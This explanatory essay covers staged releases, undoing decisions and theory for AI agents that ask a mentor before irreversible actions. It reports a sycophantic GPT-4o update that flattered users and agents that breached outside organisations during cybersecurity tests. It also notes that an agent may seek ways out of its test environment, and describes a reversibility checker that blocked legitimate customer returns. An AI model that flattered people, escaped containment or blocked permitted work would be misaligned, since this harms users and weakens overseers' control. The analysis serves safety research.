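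Rollback worked much better for Cloudflare than for CrowdStrike because Cloudflare's servers could still receive instructions, so the company restored all traffic about a minute after it reversed the change. It had suffered a similar outage on 18 November and had started building a system to roll out settings changes gradually, but had not finished it. *Code Orange Fail Small complete* describes the system Cloudflare later introduced, which gives these changes a gradual rollout, health monitoring and automatic rollback by default.

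Both companies staged the changes they considered risky and sent other changes everywhere at once. Each outage came from a change to data or settings, which engineers tend to regard as safer than a change to a program. Microsoft's policy for Azure covers both kinds of change because even a small change to settings can trigger an error already in the program.

### Releasing AI models in stages

AI companies can stage a release by limiting the number of users, the kind of user or the abilities of the model. OpenAI limited the abilities of GPT-2, a program that generated text, by releasing smaller versions first. In February 2019 it published a small version and held back the largest because it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence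 of misuse so far.

The delay gave outside researchers time to study the smaller models and work on ways to detect machine-written text. But each release was open to everyone, so the early stages limited only the model's capability. Releasing the smaller versions could reveal misuse that needed only modest ability, but not what people would do with abilities that only the largest version had.

Companies that run a model on their own servers can stage its release more like an ordinary software update. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in its ChatGPT service. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version was so agreeable that it reinforced people's doubts and anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The company began to roll back the update on 28 April.

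OpenAI's usual evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results.

A larger trial of the same kind might only have made OpenAI more confident, because if people enjoy flattery, measures of whether they like a model will improve as it becomes more sycophantic. The fault was common enough to appear in a small group, but OpenAI's measures made it look like an improvement. The table of group sizes does not apply to such a fault, because detecting it depends on someone asking the right question.

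In 2026, AI companies also restricted the first release of some models because people might misuse them. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model with a "Critical" level of ability in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company gave a limited set of organisations access on 3 September and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would receive the model's full cybersecurity abilities.

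Restrictions like these reduce exposure, but they are a poor way to find out how often people will misuse a model. A company chooses its first users partly because it trusts them, so they are the people least likely to attempt an attack. If none of them misuses the model, the company still learns little about what will happen when anyone can use it. China's choice of prosperous test sites created a similar problem, although the company has a better reason for its choice. Early access may still help if defenders use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything as capable.

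### Published weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the company's permission. OpenAI was able to withdraw the GPT-4o update by changing the version on its own servers because the public did not have the weights. If OpenAI had published them, people who had already downloaded them could have kept using that version, even after the company removed the file from its website and released a safer one.

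A company that publishes weights also loses much of its ability to detect problems, because it no longer sees how people use the model. Users can remove the model's safeguards by training it further. The company cannot rely on a small first stage, because one recipient can pass the weights to everyone else, and it cannot count on undoing the release. In terms of the simple model of expected loss given earlier, it must therefore try to reduce the chance of a serious fault before release, as with the Mars Observer.

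Before publishing a model's weights, a company can offer the model on its own servers. This trial may reveal ordinary errors and common kinds of misuse, but it gives little information about what people will do after they have altered the model, which is the risk that publication adds. Publication also has benefits, because outside researchers can examine the model closely and may find faults that its developer missed. This is an argument for publishing models whose dangers people understand fairly well. It is much weaker for a model whose worst faults may not yet be known, because no one can recall the published copies after finding a fault.

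### Testing as exposure

The stages described so far follow a period of testing that is supposed to put nobody outside the company at risk. But testing an AI *agent*, a system that can take actions as well as produce text, may put outsiders at risk, because an agent with access to other computer systems can affect them during a test just as it could after release.

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* describe evaluations in 2026 in which the two companies' agents affected the real systems of outside organisations. These organisations had not agreed to be the first group exposed to the agents, and they were exposed before either company had decided whether its agents were safe to release.

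Better isolation reduces this risk, but it can also make a test less informative. An agent may behave differently when the systems around it are simple imitations, and a company that cuts off every outside connection cannot see how the agent would use one. Drug developers also learn less from testing on animals than on people, but they know the drug will stay in the animal. If an agent can search for ways out of its test environment, the company also needs to test how well the isolation works.

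Companies can stop testing while they improve their safeguards. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. This limited immediate exposure, but suspending the evaluations also left the company with fewer ways to learn what its models could do.

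## What it takes to undo a decision

Anthropic could suspend its evaluations to keep its agents from breaking into more outside systems during them, but it could not undo the earlier intrusions. People often call a decision reversible when they mean only that they could stop acting on it. An institution that relies on reversal also needs to know how much of the earlier situation it can restore, who would do the work, and what it would cost.

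### Stopping, restoring and compensating

Stopping can prevent further harm, but it does not undo harm already done. When Merck withdrew rofecoxib, it protected future patients but did nothing for those who had already had heart attacks. With fialuridine, some of the harm occurred after patients stopped taking the drug.

*Restoration* returns a system to its state before a change, while *compensation* makes up for a harm that can't be undone. If a passenger misses a wedding because an airline cancelled their flight, the airline can refund the ticket but can't undo the missed wedding.

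*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) draws on database theory from the 1980s to classify AI agents' actions by whether they can be undone. An action is reversible if a second action can leave the world exactly as it was, as deleting a newly created file does. It is compensable if a further step can make the result acceptable, such as sending a correction after a mistaken email or paying a fee to cancel a booking. It is irreversible if no such step exists or the cost is prohibitive, as with deleting the only copy of some data.

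Zhai and colleagues argue that even a more capable agent cannot avoid the burden of compensating for a wrong action once it has taken it. This follows from their definitions, and it means that people who want reversal to be easy have to arrange it beforehand, by choosing tools with a built-in undo or by leaving irreversible steps until last. For example, a traveller can settle the dates and reserve a hotel room with free cancellation before paying for a non-refundable flight.

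### Three requirements for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint dated November 2026, set out three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly:

1. Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
2. Whoever made the change already has the authority and the means to restore that state without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen the changed state, received it or acted on it.

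CrowdStrike met the first requirement because it still had the old file, but it failed the second because it could not get that file onto machines that kept crashing. A company that publishes a model's weights fails the third, as does anyone who deletes a public message after people have read it.

The requirements also apply outside computing. A government that abolishes a housing subsidy knows the old rules and has the authority to restore them. But families may already have sold their homes, and builders may have laid off their workers. Reinstating the subsidy does not reverse those decisions, so the government can only compensate the people who made them.

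Waghmare and Sufi sort the actions of AI agents into five classes and suggest how much freedom to give an agent in each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Reading a database | Act alone |
| Restorable | All three requirements | Recording a new version of a program's files | Act, then tell someone |
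| Compensable | A further step at a known, limited cost | Adding a table to a database | Ask first, or stay within an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | Another person's help, or effort with no known limit | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall or make good the effect | Sending a message to an outsider | Never act alone |

### When an undo erases later work

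Even an exact restoration can do damage. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of removing an agent's edit from a text file, which in some cases another writer had changed after the agent.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Put back the whole saved copy | Put it back only if nobody has edited since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original file restored | Original file restored | Original file restored |
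| Another writer changed a different paragraph | Later work erased | No undo, later work kept | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| Another writer changed the same line | Later work erased | No undo, later work kept | No undo, later work kept |

The results were the same for all four versions of the file, which used different characters and line endings.

The damage in the database experiment would have been easy to miss. An agent created a table, and another user then added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's change also deleted the user's row. The database matched its original state exactly, so a check that compared only the states before the agent's change and after the undo would have reported a perfect recovery. In a third experiment, the standard command for undoing the latest change to a program's files removed another contributor's change from the recorded history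 and left the agent's in place.

The longer people use a changed system, the more of their work an undo may destroy. A safe undo therefore has to check for later changes and sometimes stop without reverting anything, which leaves the original mistake for a person to fix.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test specific claims about recovery. They used artificial data on their own computers, and no two writers made changes at the same time. Their results show that an undo can fail in these ways, but not how often it does.

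Their classification of real tools has weaker support. They drafted it with AI assistance, and Sufi, the only reviewer, rated 148 tools, mostly by approving batches of AI-proposed ratings. Only 75 of the ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the rest put the tool in a more serious class. Sufi agreed with the draft on just one of the 31 tools it had classed as restorable. The preprint does not claim independent agreement. It attributes some of the differences to assumptions about who can carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might have seen the change. Those are two of the three requirements for restoration, which are evidently hard to apply.

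### The value of waiting

There may be a good reason to put off an action that nobody can undo. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) introduced this idea to environmental economics. Suppose a government is deciding whether to let a developer build on a wilderness. If it preserves the land, it can still allow building after learning that few people value the wilderness, but it cannot get the wilderness back if it allows building and then learns that the land was precious.

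Economists call the extra value of keeping the choice open *quasi-option value*. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only when the decision-maker is uncertain, cannot reverse the action and can expect to learn more. It applies even to someone who cares only about the average result, because it does not depend on a dislike of risk.

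Suppose a project gains 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 500 otherwise. Acting irrevocably is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40 on average. If waiting costs 5 and reveals whether the project will gain or lose, the decision-maker goes ahead only when it will gain, which is worth 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85 on average. Waiting without learning anything would be worth 40 − 5 = 35, so the information is worth 50.

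Now suppose the decision-maker can act at once and undo a bad project, losing 30 instead of 500. Acting is then worth 90 − 0.1 × 30 = 87, slightly more than waiting. But if the undo fails one time in ten, a bad project loses 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 500 = 77 on average, and the value of acting falls to 82.3, which is less than the value of waiting. The table adds two cases in which waiting reveals a bad project only 80% of the time.

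| Choice | Average result if the project is good | Average result if it is bad | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act irrevocably | 100 | −500 | 40 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 95 | −5 | 85 |
| Act with an undo that always works | 100 | −30 | 87 |
| Act with an undo that fails one time in ten | 100 | −77 | 82.3 |
| Wait for a test that catches 80% of bad projects | 95 | −105 | 75 |
| Wait for that test and keep the unreliable undo | 95 | −20.4 | 83.5 |

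In the example, undoing a bad project has to work about 96% of the time to beat waiting for the full truth. If the test is imperfect, waiting for it is worse than acting with an unreliable way to undo the project, and combining the test with the option to undo is better than either alone. The example assumes that someone notices a bad project in time to undo it, which the rofecoxib case shows is far from certain.

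*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) points out that the original argument for delay assumed that information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. But a drug developer who waits does not learn what the drug does to people. In such cases, a small trial may be worth more than delay. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for instance when patients die waiting for a treatment that works.

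The argument for keeping options open also depends on the kind of choice. Arrow, Fisher and Henry studied simple choices, such as all-or-nothing investments. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the argument holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but fails when people are very unwilling to give up consumption in one period for more in another.

### Viking 1

In the example, the means of undoing the decision fails by chance, but on NASA's Viking 1 lander, a faulty update disabled the means of undoing it. The lander had been on Mars since July 1976 and could receive new instructions by radio.

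*Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983) gives JPL's account of how the lander was lost. By January 1982, three of the lander's four batteries were losing capacity. Engineers reconditioned them by discharging them deeply, but the improvement did not last. After consulting battery experts, they decided to discharge the batteries to a set voltage instead of for a set time. They sent the new commands on 19 November 1982 but never received the signal they expected from the lander.

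At first the lander's controllers suspected that low voltage had tripped a switch. A week later they discovered that they had written the new battery instructions over the settings that kept the lander's main antenna pointed at Earth.

One of the lander's two receivers had already failed, and the other was permanently connected to the main antenna. The lander therefore needed that antenna both to receive commands and to reply. In January 1982, engineers had added a safeguard in case the second receiver failed too. If the lander received nothing from Earth for about eight weeks, it would begin transmitting by itself. But it would use the same antenna, so the safeguard could not help if the antenna was pointing the wrong way.

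The engineers had also become less able to send repairs. NASA had retired the computers that once sent the lander's commands automatically, so staff loaded them by hand, at most 24 at a time. In early December, three transmissions were useless because the team had left out a required sequence. The team did not have a new automatic system working until February.

The engineers used the misplaced battery data to calculate where the antenna might be pointing, and sent commands at much higher power than usual. They also tried driving the antenna to the end of its range and back to a known position. These attempts failed, and NASA ended the mission in March 1983. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) records a plan to listen once more in May for an automatic transmission. Before the fault, NASA had expected the lander to operate until 1994.

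*Irretrievability* uses the case to argue that being able to send updates to a distant machine does not make it accessible, because an error can destroy the update channel itself. (The essay dates the update to 11 November, but JPL's record gives the 19th. It also says that the antenna lost sight of the orbiter, but controllers had switched off the last orbiter in 1980.) The argument is sound, though the channel had been useful for years before it failed. The cumulative risk of losing the channel also grows with each update. If each update had a 1% chance of cutting the link, fifty updates would have about a 40% chance of cutting it.

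The tools for undoing a change therefore need to be protected from that change. Viking's existing safeguard turned on the transmitter but did not correct the antenna settings. Its engineers could have kept those settings in a part of memory that a battery update could not alter, or programmed the lander to restore a saved copy after eight weeks of silence.

Protecting settings from change can also block a necessary correction. Viking's antenna program was valid only until 1994, so engineers could not have locked it forever if the lander had lasted longer than planned. They would have needed a way to change the settings, with more checks than for an ordinary update.

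### Collingridge's dilemma

Viking's engineers lost their means of correction in a single transmission. A society can also lose control of a technology gradually, as people come to depend on it. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the "dilemma of control". Early on, people can easily change a technology, but they know too little about its harms to tell what to change. By the time they recognise the harms, businesses and households have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

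The dilemma weakens the case for waiting, because some of the information arrives only as people use the technology, and by then undoing the decision costs more. Suppose a technology will do harm worth 500 unless someone removes it. The table uses invented figures and leaves out any harm done before removal.

| Years in use | Chance that people know of the harm | Cost of removal | Expected saving from removal |
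|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20 | 48 |
| 5 | 50% | 150 | 175 |
| 10 | 90% | 400 | 90 |
| 10, if the technology stays easy to remove | 90% | 150 | 315 |

Doubling the chance of recognising the harm in the first year would only raise the saving from 48 to 96. Keeping removal cheap raises it much more in this example, although different figures could reverse the comparison.

This was roughly Collingridge's answer. He relied less on better predictions than on choosing technologies that people could correct later. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes the qualities he looked for. Mistakes should be quick to discover and cheap to correct. Several alternatives should remain available, so that nobody depends on just one. He considered many small units safer than a few large ones that take years to build and need their own specialised infrastructure. He applied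 these ideas to nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle, among other cases.

Collingridge also described how planners can make themselves dependent on a technology. Energy planners expect demand to grow, so they build extra power stations in case it does. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply by using more energy, which seems to confirm the forecast and justify more building. Alternatives such as saving energy then look riskier than they are.

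Small units are more flexible, but they give up the savings that come with scale. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to take part in decisions about it, but that he did not say how to identify them beforehand or how to give them real influence.

Some advocates of *responsible innovation*, a movement in research policy, think societies can overcome the dilemma by involving the public and considering possible harms while researchers are still developing a technology. Genus and Stirling warn that such exercises can end up settling how to introduce a technology that others have already chosen. Early discussion also cannot reveal a harm that nobody can yet imagine, so it complements an affordable way to reverse the decision but does not replace one.

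Others reply that the dilemma is much worse for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* identifies three kinds of risk that societies have tended to manage better: risks from new technologies where people understand how the harm comes about, risks that people can guard against by building precautions into equipment and official routines, and risks from scientific research before its results are widely used.

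Collingridge called late control "extremely difficult", not impossible, in a passage quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). The case of rofecoxib suggests that the difficulty depends less on how many people use a product than on how much they have built around it. Merck could withdraw the drug despite its many users because they had other painkillers to turn to. A city built around the car has no such easy substitute.

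## How an AI system could follow these practices itself

In the cases so far, people set the margins, ran the trials and tried to undo the mistakes. An AI agent that edits files, sends messages and books flights may take hundreds of actions in one task, more than most people would check individually. To follow these practices itself, the agent has to learn which actions are dangerous without trying them all. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how machines learn from experience, gives some idea of when that is possible.

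### The "Heaven or Hell" problem

Suppose an agent has two actions and has tried neither. One leads to a high reward for ever and the other to a low reward for ever. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent that learns only by trying must either avoid both actions and give up the high reward, or take one without knowing which it is and be unable to go back.

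Most of the theory of learning by trial assumes that this cannot happen. Researchers measure an agent's *regret*, the reward it misses compared with the best way of behaving, and try to prove that its average regret per step shrinks towards zero. For example, if two slot machines pay an average of 60 and 40 pence a play, an agent could play each one 1,000 times and then keep to the better one. Its plays on the worse machine would cost it about £200, which is a fiftieth of a penny per play over a million plays.

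The slot-machine argument works only because a bad play affects no reward beyond that play's. It fails if the agent instead chooses between Heaven, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and Hell, which gives none and which it can't leave. An agent that chooses Hell loses 1 on every later step, so its average regret stays close to 1 however long it continues.

Other guarantees rely on assumptions with a similar effect. Some researchers assume that someone regularly returns the agent to its starting point, or that the agent can always get from any situation to any other. Others compare the agent's performance only with what it could still achieve from its current situation. By that measure, an agent stuck in Hell succeeds because no available action would do better. Plaut and colleagues object that a car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

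Developers could instead tell the agent beforehand which actions cause catastrophe, or give it a way of behaving that they know is safe, as some proofs assume. But developers who could list every dangerous action would have little untestable risk left.

### Learning from a mentor

A *mentor* is a supervisor whom an agent can ask what to do in the situation it faces, such as a doctor who oversees an AI doctor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that has a mentor but cannot ask all the time. They use "catastrophe" for any harm that nobody can repair, including a serious medical error. Their model runs in rounds:

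1. The agent observes its situation, which *n* numbers describe.
2. It either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. If it asks, it takes the mentor's action.
3. The action has a certain chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, provided that none has happened already. This chance is the payoff for the round.
4. The payoffs from all the rounds, multiplied together, give the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

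Small dangers accumulate because the payoffs multiply. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. To have a 99% chance, it must be about 99.999% safe in each round.

The agent never observes the payoffs, because people usually see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's chance of getting through every round without a disaster minus its own. The goal is for this total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows, whereas the usual guarantees cover only the average regret per round. The agent should also ask for help in a shrinking share of rounds, since otherwise it could ask every time.

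To ask less often, the agent has to apply old answers to new situations. The researchers assume *local generalisation*, which means that the mentor's answer for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Write *μ*(*x*, *a*) for the payoff of action *a* in situation *x*, and *m*(*x*) for the mentor's action there. For any two situations *x* and *y*,

|*μ*(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − *μ*(*x*, *m*(*y*))| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *y*)

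The constant *L* limits how quickly an old answer can become dangerous as new cases differ from the original. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor has to judge a spot on an X-ray. If *L* is 0.1 per millimetre, an agent that treats a 3.1 mm spot as the mentor treated a 3 mm one adds at most one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. If the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, this bound fails unless the agent describes the spots in a way that puts the two cases far apart.

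### Why similarity is not enough

The researchers prove that even with these assumptions, there are always problems in which the agent's regret approaches 1 if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds. A regret of 1 means the mentor is perfectly safe while the agent is sure to cause a catastrophe. The result holds even if the agent knows *L* and the whole sequence of situations in advance.

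The proof treats each situation as a point on a line divided into many sections. Each section has one perfectly safe action and one slightly dangerous action, and the agent can't learn anything about the other sections from the mentor's answer in one. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and *L* is 1. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it must guess there and will be wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong guess has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so the agent's chance of avoiding one throughout is about 1 in 77,000.

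None of these mistakes is worse than a 1 in 20,000 risk, so each might look acceptable on its own. The agent fails because the mentor's behaviour has no pattern it could use to learn the rest.

### When the agent can succeed

The researchers therefore also assume that the agent knows a set of possible policies (rules for choosing an action in each situation) that includes the mentor's, and that this set is simple enough to learn when no mistake is catastrophic.

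One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the set contains a policy to match every possible combination of answers. Suppose each policy in the set is to operate on all spots above a certain size, and that size varies by policy. For one spot, some policies operate and others do not. For two spots of different sizes, no policy operates on only the smaller one, so the VC dimension is 1. In the impossible example, any combination of answers could occur across the 10,000 sections, and the number of sections grows with the number of rounds.

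If the VC dimension is finite, the proof also requires that situations arise with some randomness. An opponent who could choose each spot exactly might keep presenting sizes close to the unknown cut-off, and the agent would keep making mistakes. (Opponents can choose freely if the policies are also simple by a stricter measure, the *Littlestone dimension*.)

The agent's algorithm limits both the number of mistakes and how dangerous each one can be. To limit the number, the agent keeps a weight for each policy, questions the mentor at random from time to time, and lowers a policy's weight when the policy disagrees with the mentor. To limit the danger, the agent checks each action a policy recommends against earlier situations in which the mentor recommended the same action. If the closest one is too different from the current situation, the agent asks the mentor before acting.

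If the agent makes at most 100 mistakes and each adds at most 1 in 100,000 to the risk, they add at most 1 in 1,000 in total. On longer runs the agent makes more mistakes, but it also uses a stricter test of similarity, so the total risk shrinks. Plaut and colleagues conclude that if an agent can learn a set of policies when mistakes are harmless, it can also learn them when mistakes may be catastrophic, provided it can ask for help.

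Like a safety margin, the similarity test protects the agent only against differences that its measure of distance includes. An agent that judged similarity as TeGenero did when it chose monkeys to test TGN1412 would have found nothing unfamiliar in the human trial and would not have asked anyone.

### From avoiding catastrophe to doing well

An agent that never acts causes no accidents, but it is no use to its owner. The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must also earn a high reward when their actions determine what situation comes next. It measures regret by comparing two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the mentor and one by the agent. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent's regret grows on every step.

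Plaut and colleagues prove that an algorithm which avoids catastrophe in every problem of the earlier kind will also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor. The result does not hold for an agent that, like the parked car, happens to be safe in one environment. The proof divides the agent's shortfall into the loss from reaching worse situations than the mentor would have reached and the loss from choosing worse actions in the situations it does reach. They also apply local generalisation to what happens after each action, so that an agent following an answer from a similar situation usually ends up close to where the mentor would have taken it. The small differences add up over *T* steps, and the regret in reward is at most *T* + 1 times the regret for catastrophe.

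For situations described by *n* numbers, the total regret over *T* steps grows no faster than *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), apart from constants and a logarithm. The limit on the average regret per step therefore shrinks as *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 2). To halve that limit, the agent needs 2 to the power (2*n* + 2) times as many steps.

| Numbers that describe a situation (*n*) | Exponent of total regret | Increase in steps needed to halve average regret | Limit on average regret after a million steps, if it starts at 1 |
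|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 16 times | 0.03 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 64 times | 0.10 |
| 5 | 11/12 | 4,096 times | 0.32 |
| 10 | 21/22 | about 4.2 million times | 0.53 |

The limit on the number of questions has the same exponent, so an agent in a complicated environment may take a very long time to become independent. These figures are for the worst case, and an agent may do much better in an easier environment, but ten numbers are very few for describing a patient or a busy road.

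Progress is slow because there are so many different situations. An agent that needs an example every tenth of the way along a line needs about 10 examples, but in ten dimensions the same spacing requires about 10 billion. An earlier study by Ortner and Ryabko assumed that agents could recover from every mistake and found the same exponent. So with a suitable mentor, irreversible mistakes need not make the guaranteed bound shrink more slowly.

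The researchers say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a great deal of computation, complete information about its situation and a perfect way to recognize unfamiliar situations, which is a major unsolved problem. They suggest giving the agent recorded examples at the start. This could greatly reduce the number of questions it has to ask, although records of past decisions may contain few of the rare cases in which asking matters most.

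### Earlier designs for cautious agents

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter studied *pessimistic* agents in 2020. Such an agent considers several theories of how the world works and judges each action by its outcome under the worst theory it still finds plausible. It can let a mentor decide instead of taking a risk. Plaut and colleagues point out that these agents' reward guarantees compare the reward they earn only with what they could still earn after any mistakes.

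Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2019 that an agent should delegate risky choices to an adviser. If the adviser never takes an unsafe action and sometimes takes the best one, the agent can eventually do better than its adviser, whereas the algorithms in the Plaut papers are guaranteed only to come close to the mentor's performance. But Kosoy's proof assumes a limited number of situations and a limited list of possible worlds, so the agent could ask about every situation given enough time.

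Other researchers have proposed penalising an agent when its action makes other situations unreachable. An agent that breaks a vase loses some reward because it can no longer reach any situation in which the vase is whole. This approach needs no mentor, but it requires information about which situations can lead to which others. In a method that Plaut and colleagues attribute to Grinsztajn and others, the agent learns this from the order of events. If one situation always comes before another, the agent infers that it cannot return from the second to the first.

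| Design | What the agent needs beforehand |
|---|---|
| Pessimism | Theories that include the true one or a close approximation, and a way to update their probabilities |
| Delegation | A finite list of possible worlds and an adviser who never acts unsafely |
| Penalty for lost options | Knowledge of which situations it can reach from which, and a size for the penalty |
| Asking in unfamiliar situations | A set of policies that includes the mentor's, a reliable measure of similarity, and a mentor |

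A penalty for lost options does not solve the Heaven or Hell problem. Both places are permanent, so the penalty would give the agent the same reason to avoid both. The agent can keep its options open, as Arrow, Fisher and Henry recommended for the wilderness, but it still needs some way to learn which action is good.

### How often current agents act irreversibly

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 *tool calls*, individual uses of a tool such as running a program or sending a message. The calls came from customers' agents running on the company's Claude models. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

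Even a 0.8% rate of irreversible actions adds up over a long task. If each of 100 actions independently had this chance of being irreversible, the task would have a 55% chance of including at least one. In practice, irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so many tasks would have none and others would have several.

The classification is also uncertain because Claude judged the calls itself, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. They could not tell real work from tests. Almost half of the calls were for software engineering, where saved copies make many mistakes easy to undo, so agents may act irreversibly more often as they spread to other work.

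Anthropic also studied Claude Code, its programming agent, which asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The company trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. Asking more often on complex tasks looks like the behaviour the theory recommends, but a complex task is not necessarily unfamiliar or dangerous. When Claude Code stopped, it did so 35% of the time to offer the user a choice of approaches and only 11% of the time to get approval before an action. Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

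Users also check fewer actions beforehand as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without approval for each action in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they still watch the agent and step in when necessary. That may be enough for programming, where a user can usually restore a file, but interrupting an agent after it has emailed a customer is too late.

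### Blocking actions that have no undo

Developers can also make an agent check, before it acts, whether the action can be undone. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a program that does this. An expert first lists which actions reverse which others, and how completely. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it and scores that sequence from 0 to 1. An exact reversal scores close to 1, a cancellation with a fee scores less, and an action with irreversible outside effects scores 0. The weakest step determines the sequence's score, and POLAR blocks the action if the score is below 0.8.

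The researchers tested POLAR with six AI models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. It raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. At the airline, four models scored 0.11 to 0.18 higher with POLAR, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest scored lower. At the shop, the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21. POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods there, which customers may legitimately want.

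Even the gains at the airline may have little to do with reversibility. In one version, the researchers removed every way of undoing an action except exact reversal. The airline list contained no exact reversals, so POLAR blocked nearly every change, yet the score rose by about as much as with the full list. A weak agent may do better because it makes fewer changes. The researchers also had no independent judgement of which blocked actions were harmful, so they could not tell whether POLAR prevented any harm.

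POLAR's list can also be wrong. The program does not test whether the undo works, and if the list omits an irreversible effect, the program could approve a dangerous action. A less strict version asks the user to confirm an action instead of blocking it, which is closer to asking a mentor. Kang and colleagues report no comparison for that version because their records of the results conflicted.

### Going back to an earlier state

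*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that allows an agent to make mistakes but makes them easier to undo. It saves the agent's files and its record of the task before each decision. If the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier point, restore both to that point and leave itself a note about what went wrong. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 82 long engineering tasks.

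| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No way to go back | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Does not restore the files | 43.9% |
| Does not restore the record of the task | 65.9% |
| Leaves no note | 51.2% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than having no way to go back. An agent that restores its record of the task but not its files loses its record of changes that remain in the files, and one that leaves no note may repeat its mistake.

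The researchers also took 50 runs that had already failed and had GPT-5.4 try again from the same state. It completed 30% of the tasks with AgentRewind and 8% without. In another test, a separate model reviewed every action and rejected any it classified as unsafe. Blocking actions again held back a capable agent, with GPT-5.4 completing markedly fewer tasks than when it carried on without review.

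AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace. It cannot recall a message or reverse a change in an outside service, so it can meet the three requirements for exact restoration only inside that workspace. The agents in the main test also had unusually good help in detecting mistakes, because a checking program reported the first unmet requirement each time they submitted their work. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an established set of tasks, success rose by less than in the main test, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

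Few other systems include a way to undo their decisions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next. Only 27 included any means of undoing decisions based on that information. None reported how often recovery succeeded, or what resources it took, after the stored information had become corrupted. The survey is not a complete count, but it searched especially hard for work on rollback and similar safeguards, so the low number is unlikely to result from too little searching.

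### When the mentor does not know

Viking 1's engineers consulted battery experts before the update that ended contact with the lander, but the danger lay outside those experts' field. An AI agent could likewise recognise that a decision is risky but consult someone whose expertise doesn't cover the actual danger.

The guarantees in the Plaut papers do not cover this, because they measure the agent against its mentor. If the mentor has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent with no regret may have a 40% chance as well. The mentor in these models also always answers with an action, never with "I don't know". The agent cannot tell a confident answer from a guess, and it will apply a wrong answer to every situation it considers similar.

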